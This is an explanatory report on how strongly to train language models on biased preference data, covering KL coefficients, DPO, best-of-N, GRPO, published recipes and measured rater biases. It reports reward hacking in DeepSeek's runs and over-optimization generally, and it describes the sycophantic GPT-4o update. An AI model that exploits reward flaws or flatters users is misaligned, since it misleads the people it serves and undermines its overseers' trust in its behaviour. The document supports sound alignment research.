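# How strongly to train a language model on preference data with known biases

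## What does it mean to train more or less strongly on preferences?

To build a chat model, developers train a neural network to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing, fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and then train it further on preference data, meaning records of which of two answers to the same prompt a rater judged better. This last stage became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), though the raters are now often AI models. Both human and AI raters have biases. Many favour longer answers, or answers that agree with the user, more than the quality of those answers justifies, and a model trained on their choices can learn the bias along with the judgement.

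How much a model picks up from preference data depends partly on how strongly developers train it. Stronger training moves the model further from where it started and closer to what the raters appeared to want. Developers control this strength through a few numerical settings, and the mathematics behind them is short enough to set out in full.

### From a rater's choice to a reward

A rater sees a prompt with two answers and picks one. In some interfaces, raters also mark how much better that answer is. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes an eight-point scale for this, with no midpoint and so no ties. Developers usually reduce these ratings to a choice of A or B before training on them. The preferred answer may still be incorrect, since the rater only compared it with the other one.

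To turn such bits into scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives every answer a number, its reward r, and makes the chance that one answer beats another depend only on the gap between their rewards:

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Equal rewards give even odds. A gap of 1 gives A a 73% chance of winning, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The formula can also be used to calculate the gap from the raters' choices. If they choose A 73% of the time, the gap is 1. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons can reveal only these gaps, so adding 10 to every reward changes no prediction. The size of the gaps reflects how consistently the raters chose.

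No team can collect ratings for every possible answer, so developers train a reward model to predict them. They take a pretrained language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number. They then adjust the weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over the data. The reward model can then score answers that no rater saw. Its score is also called the proxy reward, because it stands in for real quality.

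### The objective and its exact solution

The language model then trains to earn a high reward without moving too far from its starting point. For each prompt, developers look for the distribution over answers, π, that maximises

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The reference model, π_ref, is the model before preference training. KL divergence measures how far π has moved from it. It is the average, over answers sampled from the trained model, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer is under π than under π_ref. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. At a divergence of 1 nat, the trained model's answers are, in geometric mean, 2.7 times as probable as they were before training. Teams estimate the divergence during a run by sampling answers, scoring the tokens under both models and subtracting the log probabilities, as Lambert's *Lecture 10* explains. The weight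 β is the KL coefficient, and a larger β means weaker training.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on answers that resemble its training data, so its scores become unreliable when the language model's answers drift far from that data. Without the penalty, the language model may also come to produce only a few high-scoring answers.

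This objective has an exact solution:

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The formula multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(r/β), and Z rescales the results so that they sum to one. Substituting the formula into the objective shows that the objective equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence between π and this distribution. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the objective is highest when π equals this distribution.

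For example, a prompt might have only two possible answers. The reference model gives the first 70% of the time and the second 30% of the time, and the reward model scores them 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, multiplying the second answer's probability by exp(2), or 7.39, gives 2.22, while the first answer's stays at 0.70. Dividing by their sum, 2.92, gives the second answer a new probability of 76%. Other values of β give the following results.

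| KL coefficient β | Tilt 1/β | Factor exp(1/β) | New probability of the second answer | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 41% | 0.03 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.72 | 54% | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 7.39 | 76% | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 54.6 | 96% | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 22,026 | 99.99% | 1.20 |

The inverse of the KL coefficient, t = 1/β, is called the tilt. It is often easier to think about because it rises as training gets stronger. In the table, the two rewards stay fixed while the tilt increases, which turns a modest difference in score into near certainty. The divergence levels off at 1.20 nats because the model cannot give the second answer a probability above 100%. The limit is much higher for paragraph-long answers, because each one starts out extremely improbable.

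Instead of fixing the penalty, some teams prefer to set a KL budget, the largest divergence they will allow, and maximise reward within it. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves that the two forms are equivalent, because each KL coefficient gives the same solution as a budget equal to that solution's KL divergence. In the example, β = 0.5 and a budget of 0.45 nats produce the same model.

For a given reward, the ideal models at different KL coefficients lie on a single path that starts at the reference model. Each is a geometric mixture of the reference model and any one trained model, and only the mixing weight changes. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) uses this to approximate weaker or stronger training without a new run. A team can train once, then blend the two models' probabilities as they generate text.

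### Two other routes: DPO and best-of-N

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, dispenses with the separate reward model. The exact solution, rearranged, expresses the reward through the language model's own probabilities:

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

The term with Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels in the gap between two answers, and Bradley-Terry needs only the gap. Putting this expression into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the language model itself:

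−log σ( β log(π(winner)/π_ref(winner)) − β log(π(loser)/π_ref(loser)) )

Training on a preference pair raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, compared with the reference model. The KL coefficient β sets how large this change must be to express a given preference. For a 90% preference, the log of the winner-to-loser probability ratio must exceed its value under the reference model by 2.2/β, which is 4.4 nats at β = 0.5 and 22 nats at β = 0.1.

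DPO and the two-step method have the same optimum when the Bradley-Terry model fits the preferences. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove this in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, and also show that the penalty weighted by β has no effect when every label on a pair favours the same answer. Fitting a 100% win rate requires an infinite Bradley-Terry reward gap, which stays infinite when divided by any β, so the ideal model never gives the losing answer. This case is common, because a pair with only one label always looks unanimous. A separate reward model reduces the problem in practice, since it rarely fits the data well enough to produce enormous gaps. DPO has no separate reward model, so the length of the training run matters more for DPO than the exact solution would suggest. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) also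 finds that the two methods agree only under certain conditions, and adds explicit constraints to the objective to handle the cases where DPO fails.

Best-of-N leaves the model's weights unchanged. The system samples N answers from the reference model, scores them with the reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that this still reweights the reference model's answers. If u is the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher than a given answer, and ties are negligible, selection multiplies that answer's probability by N × u^(N−1). At N = 16, an answer at the 90th percentile becomes 3.3 times as likely, while one at the median falls to about a two-thousandth of its original probability. A larger N acts like a larger tilt, but the factor depends only on an answer's rank, not on how far its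 score is above or below the others.

Researchers usually place best-of-N on the same scale as training with the formula

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

For N = 16, this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats. For N = 4 it is 0.64, and for N = 256 it is 4.55. Each doubling of a large N adds roughly 0.69 nats but doubles the compute, so best-of-N is an inefficient way to move far from the original model.

The formula is an upper bound on the divergence, although many papers have treated it as exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample with two equally likely answers, where the true divergence can never exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is accurate when the N samples are unlikely to include the same answer twice, which holds for most long replies at moderate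 N. For yes-or-no questions, it can severely overstate the divergence.

### What makes training stronger

The exact solution describes where training would end if it ran to completion in a model flexible enough to represent the answer. A real run stops short of that point or goes past it. Training strength means how far preference training moves the model. The KL coefficient, the learning rate (the size of each update to the weights), the number of steps and the scale of the reward together determine it.

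The KL coefficient, β, determines the exact solution to the training objective. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) derives that the KL divergence at this solution is at most the gain in reward divided by β. In the two-answer example with β = 0.5, the reward rises by 0.46, so the limit is 0.92 nats, and the actual divergence is 0.45 nats. The limit applies only to the exact solution, and the paper warns that a model can overshoot it if training goes on too long.

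Training for fewer steps and raising the KL coefficient, β, can partly substitute for each other. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from failed training runs, describes over-optimization, in which reward and KL divergence keep rising while scores on held-out tests fall, typically over steps 100 to 300. It recommends raising β to at least 0.001 or stopping earlier. If β were zero, the exact solution would put all probability on the top-scoring answer, so the model's movement toward that solution would be limited mainly by the learning rate and the number of steps.

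The learning rate is harder to interpret because its effect depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) measured how far models with 1.2 billion parameters drifted during reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. AdamW moved them further than Muon, a newer optimiser, at the same learning rate. But Muon moved two Qwen3 models further than AdamW did when the learning rate was tuned separately for each optimiser. A learning rate taken from another team's recipe is therefore a poor guide to drift unless the optimiser is also the same.

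Two runs with the same divergence can also differ in quality. *SP3O* (2026) plotted the toxicity of a model's output against KL divergence for several training methods and learning rates. Lowering the learning rate improved the curve only down to 0.00001 for most methods and 0.00002 for DPO, which suggests that higher rates caused more drift for the same result. Some teams also periodically reset the reference model to the current model and continue training. In the exact solution, k rounds of this at coefficient β give the same tilt as one round at β/k, so three rounds at 0.3 match one at 0.1. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) confirmed the match for the proxy reward, but found that the true reward was significantly higher with the resets. The result therefore depends on how training reaches a given tilt, which the exact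 solution does not account for.

Reward scale is the setting that people most easily overlook. Multiply every reward by a constant c and the objective becomes

c × expected reward − β × KL = c × (expected reward − (β/c) × KL)

The c in front of the bracket does not change which model is best, so multiplying the reward by c is the same as dividing β by c. For example, doubling all rewards at β = 0.1 gives the same solution as leaving them alone at β = 0.05. A KL coefficient therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the reward's scale. *Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (2024) used coefficients of 5, 50 and 500, while Lambert cites 0.05 as the fixed value in one current open-source training library. But the 2024 paper's reward was a negative squared error of large magnitude, so a coefficient of 500 there does not necessarily mean weak training.

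Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method, is an exception to this rule. It samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, so any constant c multiplying the rewards cancels. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that the method's solution is also no longer the exponential reweighting. In a group of two, the better-scoring answer always receives +1 and the other −1, so rewards of 0.50 and 0.53 push the model as hard as rewards of 0 and 1. If two answers are otherwise equal, a tiny bonus for length can therefore decide the whole update. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) interprets the division as an adaptive step size, which ties reward scale to the learning rate as well. For rewards between 0 and 1, the standard deviation is at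 most one half, so the division at least doubles the signal. *Plan-R1* (2025) notes that removing the division without retuning β lets the KL penalty dominate.

Papers on this subject use β in two opposite senses. Rafailov and colleagues multiply the KL term by β, so a larger β means weaker training. Shapira and colleagues multiply it by 1/β, so a larger β means stronger training, and their β = 10 is equivalent to β = 0.1 in Rafailov and colleagues' notation. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues call the coefficient τ, as do Liu and colleagues, who also use β for a rater's reliability. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses β for the amount of randomness in the labels. From here on, β means the KL coefficient, so a larger β means weaker training, and the tilt is 1/β.

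### Label noise and rater bias

The kind of mistake raters make matters more than the number of mistakes. Suppose a team collects one label on each of 1,000 pairs of answers, and the true reward gap in each pair is 2. The better answer is longer in 500 pairs and shorter in the other 500. One group of raters makes random mistakes and picks the better answer 88% of the time, whatever its length. A second group judges quality equally well, but every rater in it also adds 0.5 to the reward of the longer answer without noticing. They see a gap of 2.5 when the better answer is longer and 1.5 when it is shorter.

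| Expected result | Random slips only | All raters add 0.5 for length |
|---|---|---|
| Better answer wins when it is longer (of 500) | 440 | 462 |
| Better answer wins when it is shorter (of 500) | 440 | 409 |
| Better answer wins overall (of 1,000) | 880 | 871 |
| Longer answer wins (of 1,000) | 500 | 553 |
| Estimated length bonus, 1,000 labels | 0 ± 0.1 | 0.5 ± 0.1 |
| Estimated length bonus, 100,000 labels | 0 ± 0.01 | 0.5 ± 0.01 |

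The two groups are almost equally accurate, at 88% and 87%, but the last two rows show how they differ (the ranges are one standard error). With more labels, the first group's estimate approaches zero, the correct value, while the second group's approaches 0.5. Adding labels averages out label noise, but it only makes the measurement of rater bias more precise.

The exact solution then depends on whatever the reward model has learned. If two equally good answers start with even odds and β = 0.1, the second group's bonus multiplies the odds of the longer one by exp(5), about 148, and more data would not lower that figure. Noise can also do damage when data are scarce. A chance error of 0.1 in the first group's estimate shifts the odds by a factor of 2.7 in either direction, but with 100,000 labels the typical factor shrinks to 1.1.

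Noise also has a milder effect that persists in large datasets. If a tenth of all labels flip at random, a 73% win rate becomes 68% and the fitted reward gap falls from 1 to 0.78, but the order of the answers stays the same. In this case the smaller gap acts like a larger KL coefficient, so noisy labels weaken training a little by themselves. To test the effect of noise directly, Aouad and colleagues used a large reward model as a stand-in for the true judge, had it label 300,000 pairs, and trained much smaller reward models on the labels. In some runs the label always went to the better answer, and in others they drew it at random with Bradley-Terry odds. In both cases, quality rose roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

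Real raters seldom divide so neatly into the two groups. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) considers raters whose judgement shifts under stressful working conditions. The paper is a hypothesis with illustrative numbers, but its arithmetic holds for any bias. If a fraction f of the labels comes from raters whose chance of choosing a certain kind of answer has shifted by δ, the average chance shifts by f × δ, even when the raters work independently. If a fifth of the labels shift by 15 percentage points, a 50% preference becomes 53%, and the reward model learns a reward gap of 0.12. Shared conditions also make raters err together. In groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 raters provide only as much information as 48 independent ones, so a team that judges precision by its number of labels will greatly overestimate how precisely it has measured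 a bias. Nobody has yet measured that correlation directly among preference raters.

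## How do laboratories set the KL coefficient, learning rate and number of steps?

Laboratories mostly choose these settings by trial and error. They start from an earlier recipe, vary one or two values, and keep the model that does best on benchmarks and in informal testing. In the published recipes described below, no team calculated these settings from a measured rater bias, but in a few cases a team changed its recipe after seeing what a flawed preference signal did to the model.

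### Published settings

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue stories in a positive or descriptive style in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method of which GRPO is a later, simpler version. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two reasoning models that DeepSeek trained with GRPO. R1-Zero was rewarded only for what a program could check, while R1 also learned from preference rewards in its last stage of training.

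The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) published its DPO settings in *Olmo 3* (2025). The Olmo 3 Think models write out their reasoning before answering, and the Instruct models answer directly. Two more papers use no KL penalty. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) trains on mathematics problems, and the *Leum-VL Technical Report* (2026) describes a vision-language model.

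| Recipe | Method | KL coefficient | Learning rate (×10⁻⁶) | Length of training | Basis for the choice, where given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, style tasks | PPO, human preferences | Fixed, or adjusted to reach a target KL | 14.1 | 2 million answers (about 1,950 batches) | Target KL makes runs comparable |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, R1-Zero | GRPO, checked rewards | 0.001 | 3 | 10,400 steps | – |
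| *DeepSeek-R1*, last stage of R1 | GRPO, checked and preference rewards | 0.001 | 3 | 1,700 steps, with preference rewards in the last 400 | Reward hacking with more preference steps |
| *Olmo 3*, Think 7B | DPO | 5, per token | 0.08 | 150,000 pairs (about 1,170 steps) | Sweep of learning rate and dataset size |
| *Olmo 3*, Think 32B | DPO | 5, per token | 0.07 | 200,000 pairs (about 1,560 steps) | Same |
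| *Olmo 3*, Instruct 7B | DPO | 5, per token | 1 | 260,000 pairs (about 2,030 steps) | Same, plus a sweep of length filters |
| *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* | Reinforcement learning, checked rewards | 0 | 1 | 140 steps (about 20 epochs) | Earlier work |
| *Leum-VL Technical Report* | GRPO, mostly perception tasks | 0 | 1, falling to 0.1 | 150 steps | Light settings for perception tasks |

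The KL coefficients in the table are on different scales. Ai2's value of 5 would make training very weak in ordinary DPO, but Ai2's version divides each answer's log probability ratio by the number of tokens in the answer. For a pair of 500-token answers, 5 therefore has the same effect as 0.01 in ordinary DPO. For a pair of 10,000-token reasoning traces, it has the same effect as 0.0005.

Other teams' KL coefficients are consistent with this conversion. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) tried values from 0.01 to 0.3 for ordinary DPO and from 0.3 to 3 for a normalised version. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), which repeated the training of Ai2's earlier OLMo 2 1B model, also used a coefficient of 5 with the length-normalised loss.

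DeepSeek's KL coefficient of 0.001 needs a different adjustment because the company reset the reference model every 400 steps. The penalty measured only the drift since the last reset, so the model could move far from its starting point over the whole run.

### How teams search for good values

Ai2 varied the learning rate and the number of preference pairs for each Olmo 3 model and kept the other DPO settings fixed, including β. Each run went through the data once, so the number of pairs also determined the number of steps. With one type of preference pair, scores on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval and the logic benchmark ZebraLogic rose until about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, then levelled off or fell. Scores on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition were still improving at that point.

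No single run length was best for all three tests, so the team compromised. It picked candidate models by their benchmark scores, then asked each one a set of questions and judged the answers informally, which it called a "vibe test". The final Instruct dataset had more than 100,000 pairs because it combined several types of data.

Copying another team's settings can hurt a model's performance. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model over a grid of learning rates and KL coefficients. At 4 billion parameters, the best combination was 295 Elo points ahead of the worst, so it would win about 84.5% of direct comparisons. The gain from DPO over the model before preference training was only 176 points, and the worst combinations left the model below its starting point.

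The best learning rate also changed with model size, rising between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters and then falling as models grew to 14 billion. Settings that worked on one preference dataset did not reliably work on another, even for the same model.

Reinforcement learning on checked rewards may be less sensitive to the learning rate. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes a trillion-parameter model, found very similar rewards and answer lengths at learning rates of 1, 2 and 3 millionths, but that range is narrow. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the best learning rate was 0.4 millionths for chat quality and 2 millionths, five times as high, for fixed benchmarks such as mathematics and science questions.

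Mahadik and colleagues found that DPO loss on held-out preference pairs, the obvious measure for comparing settings, is unreliable. On a chat-quality scale from 0 for the best combination of settings in the grid to 1 for the worst, the combinations with the lowest loss averaged 0.62. For the smallest model, the combination with the lowest loss was the worst in the grid.

Chat benchmarks ranked the settings more consistently, but most such benchmarks use a language model as the judge, and that judge can have the same biases as the raters behind the preference data. Two different judges agreed closely on the rankings for all but the smallest model, though according to the study this does not rule out biases that both judges share. If the raters and the judge both favour long answers, a search could select the settings that exploit this preference most. One of the study's four chat benchmarks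 corrects for length. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the chat judges favoured the lower learning rate, so the search did not simply reward stronger training.

### Adjusting β to reach a target KL

Two runs with the same KL coefficient can drift by different amounts. Ziegler and colleagues found that models trained with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments, they therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust β during training. Each update has four steps:

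1. Measure the current KL divergence from the reference model.
2. Subtract the target and divide by the target, which gives the relative error.
3. Limit this error to between −0.2 and 0.2.
4. Multiply β by 1 + 0.1 × the limited error.

One of their experiments used a target of 8 nats. If the measured divergence is 12 nats, the relative error is 0.5, which the third step cuts to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. At 8.4 nats, the error is 0.05 and β rises by 0.5%. At 6 nats, the error of −0.25 is cut to −0.2, and β falls by 2%. Since no update can raise β by more than 2%, doubling it takes at least 35 updates. A single noisy measurement therefore has little effect, but β can still change greatly over a run of nearly 2,000 batches.

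With the controller, a laboratory chooses a target KL divergence instead of a KL coefficient, β. The scale of the reward also matters less. If all rewards double, the model starts to drift further, and the controller raises β until the divergence returns to the target.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trains a model on a reward derived from the changes that reinforcement learning made to another model. The scale of that reward depends on a KL coefficient that nobody can recover from the finished models. No single coefficient can suit every pair of models, so the method adjusts it during training, using the sign of the reward instead of a target divergence.

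Someone still has to decide how much drift is acceptable. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) used an adaptive penalty with starting coefficients between 0.2 and 0.4, and discarded any run that ended with a KL divergence above 20. In those experiments, higher divergence was associated with repetitive text that exploited the reward. The limit was based on failed runs, so a different reward or task could need a different one.

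A controller can also correct too late. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) tested PPO with an adaptive coefficient that started at 0.05, and the reward began to fall partway through the run. By then the model had moved so far from the original that the penalty outweighed the reward. The 2019 update rule allows this overshoot because it keeps raising β while the divergence is above the target, even if the divergence is already falling.

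According to Lambert, most current recipes have returned to a small fixed KL coefficient or no KL penalty. The widely used training library TRL has deleted its adaptive KL controller. The fixed value of 0.05 mentioned earlier comes from Ai2's library, open-instruct.

Changes in training methods help explain the return to fixed values. In older PPO recipes, the penalty is part of the reward. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward model usually scores the finished answer, while the KL penalty applies to each token. DeepSeek's version of GRPO subtracts the penalty separately, after rescaling the rewards, so a given β has a more consistent effect from one reward to another and a controller is less necessary. DPO trains on a fixed set of answers without needing to sample from the model, so it does not produce the measurements that a controller needs.

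A fixed coefficient is also simpler. A controller needs a target, a starting value, an adjustment speed and a limit on each change, and it changes the objective throughout the run. When the coefficient is as small as 0.001, the learning rate and the number of steps probably limit the drift more than the penalty does, so adjusting the penalty would help little.

### Why some recipes have no KL penalty

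Unlike a reward model, a program that checks the final answer to a mathematics problem against a known solution is as accurate on unusual answers as on familiar ones. The KL penalty is therefore less necessary, and it can prevent useful changes. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* gives these reasons for setting the KL coefficient to zero, and cites earlier findings that the penalty can harm performance when the reward is exact.

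Developers of several recent large models also omit the KL penalty. Lambert reports that the developers of GLM-5 removed it to speed up improvement, and that Moonshot's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference model. For TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and co-workers found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, and they chose a coefficient of zero.

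Even without a KL penalty, a model may not move far from the original. The Leum-VL team trained without one, and the KL divergence they measured stayed below 0.3 over 150 steps. Many recipes also limit how far the model can move from the slightly older copy that generated the training answers. This helps keep each update stable, but many small updates can still add up to a large change from the original model.

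*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that without the KL penalty, the objective makes no reference to the original model. Even when the reward is exact, this can lead to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities that the new training does not exercise. Some teams therefore keep a penalty. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) uses a coefficient of 0.01 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ when training agents.

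The case for dropping the penalty does not carry over to preference rewards. A reward model trained on biased preferences may give a wrong answer credit for being long, whereas a program that checks answers does not. In the earlier example, the raters' length bonus multiplied the odds of the longer answer by 148 at β = 0.1. As β approaches zero, that factor grows without limit, and even a much smaller bias would make the ideal model always choose the longer of two equally good answers. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, argues that RLHF can never fully avoid over-optimization because its reward is a learned model.

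Ai2 dropped the KL penalty from Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage, although another language model judged the answers to general chat prompts. These made up about 20% of the prompts for the Think models and 29% for the Instruct models. Ai2 says that removing the penalty allowed freer updates and did not cause over-optimization or instability.

Ai2 suggests that mixing different kinds of tasks may have helped. When it trained a model only to follow precise formatting instructions, the model's AlpacaEval score fell as its score on that skill rose. With mixed training, the model followed instructions about as well and kept its AlpacaEval score. The mixed run also got lower training rewards in each area than separate runs did, but scored no worse on the final tests, which is consistent with it exploiting the rewards less.

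Olmo 3's final chat scores are mixed. On the version of AlpacaEval that corrects for length, the 7B Think model improved from 50.6 to 52.1 during reinforcement learning, but the 7B Instruct model fell from 43.3 to 40.9. The 32B Instruct model fell from 69.7 to 59.8, even as its score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition rose from 23.3 to 57.9. The heavy emphasis on mathematics, code and formatting, rather than the missing KL penalty, could account for the lower chat scores, but Olmo 3 is still only weak evidence that a judge's preferences are safe to train on without the penalty.

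### When a flawed preference signal changed the recipe

DeepSeek is the clearest example of a team limiting training because of a preference reward. To build its reward model for helpfulness, it used an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, to compare pairs of answers. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times with the answers in random order, so that any bias toward the first answer would tend to cancel out. To reduce length bias, DeepSeek made sure that the preferred and rejected answers had similar lengths across the dataset. It kept only the 66,000 pairs with a clear difference in score.

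These precautions did not prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns high rewards by exploiting flaws in the reward. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model's performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage. It used program-checked rewards for reasoning tasks throughout. It did not use a learned reward model for those tasks, partly because it had found such models vulnerable to hacking in large-scale training.

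This approach limits learning from the flawed reward without reducing learning from the reliable one, whereas a higher KL coefficient would have limited both. But DeepSeek based the change on the reward hacking it had observed, and *DeepSeek-R1* does not identify which bias caused it or derive the figure of 400 from that bias's size.

Ai2 came closer to basing a choice on a measurement. It found that the preferred answers in its preference pairs for Olmo 3 Instruct were often much longer than the rejected ones. In a fifth of the pairs judged by a GPT model, the preferred answer was at least 538 tokens longer. In other pairs, Ai2 used no judge and always preferred a large model's answer to a small model's. In a fifth of those, the preferred answer was at least 564 tokens longer.

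Ai2 then filtered its chat and multi-turn data so that the two answers in each pair differed by no more than 100 tokens. It trained models with several limits, took the best model at each limit, and chose among these by weighing performance against answer length and testing the models informally. Shorter answers lowered scores somewhat on mathematics benchmarks, but the team almost always preferred them in its own tests. The length-controlled model also did better after reinforcement learning, and Ai2 suggests this was because shorter answers made better use of the 8,000 tokens available for each response.

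The length gap that Ai2 measured is not the same as rater bias. Some longer answers are better because they contain more useful information, and in the pairs without a judge the gap came entirely from how the two models write. Ai2 used the measurement to change the data, choosing the exact limit by trial, but not to calculate a KL coefficient, a learning rate or a number of steps.

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to agree with and please the user. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

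OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. Its longer account of May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes. OpenAI believed that together these changes had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

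Suppose the main reward subtracts 0.3 from a flattering answer, while the user-feedback reward adds 0.5 times a weight. If the weight is 0.4, the total effect is −0.1, and training with β = 0.1 cuts the odds of flattery to 37% of their original value. If the weight is 0.8, the total effect is +0.1, and the same training multiplies the odds by 2.7. A higher KL coefficient would make either change smaller, but only changing the rewards or their weights could turn the increase into a decrease.

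OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Those user trials relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to training, so a bias towards agreeable answers could affect both. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before the release.

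Afterwards, OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, add tests for sycophancy, and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release. Neither post gives the KL coefficient, learning rate, number of steps or reward weights, so outsiders cannot tell how much the strength of training contributed.

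## Which rater biases are known, and how well can they be measured?

The best-documented rater biases favour longer answers, list formatting, agreement with the user and a confident tone. Among human raters, each of these features usually raises an answer's chance of being preferred from 50% to between about 52% and 66%. AI judges sometimes show much stronger biases. Researchers can measure these effects precisely within one dataset, but their sizes differ between datasets. Few of the measurements separate a preference for a feature from a preference for other qualities that tend to accompany it.

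### How large the known biases are

Always picking the longer answer predicts human choices better than chance. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), a language model told to prefer longer answers matched 57.1% of human votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two unnamed models. It also matched 57.7% of choices in PRISM, a dataset from 1,500 people in 75 countries. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that preferred answers to clinical cases were also systematically longer, even though preference was associated with worse scores on safety-critical measures.

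The evidence on formatting is harder to interpret. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs of answers from Skywork, which developers have used to train several open reward models. When only one answer in a pair used a list, it won 65.5% of the time. The paper treats these labels as human choices, but Skywork combines several datasets, including one designed to counter judges' biases. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang) found that length had the largest effect of any style feature, while headers, bold text and lists mattered much less.

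Two studies measured whether raters favour answers that agree with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of crowdworkers' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was among the most predictive of 23 features, though no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade answers on a seven-level scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The answers came from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by people in five countries. The two answers in a pair most often got the same grade. When the grades differed, raters chose the more agreeable answer slightly more often.

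Confident tone has the least evidence. Sharma and colleagues included a feature for "authoritative and assertive" answers, and in some versions of their analysis it predicted choices better than agreement did. Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) measured the related effect of an upbeat tone and found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also narrowly beat neutral ones, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them.

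The table puts these results on a common scale by using the Bradley-Terry formula to convert each win rate into a reward gap. A reward model would learn this gap if nothing else distinguished the answers.

| Favoured feature | Win rate | Reward gap | Raters and data | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer | 57.1% | 0.29 | People, Chatbot Arena | *Reward Bias Substitution* |
| Longer answer | 57.7% | 0.31 | People, PRISM | *Reward Bias Substitution* |
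| List formatting | 65.5% | 0.64 | Mixed datasets, Skywork | Bharadwaj and colleagues |
| More agreeable answer, ties left out | 58.8% | 0.35 | People, HH-RLHF | Bhattacharjee and colleagues |
| More agreeable answer, ties left out | 58.9% | 0.36 | People, Chatbot Arena | Bhattacharjee and colleagues |
| More agreeable answer, ties left out | 52.5% | 0.10 | People, Community Alignment | Bhattacharjee and colleagues |
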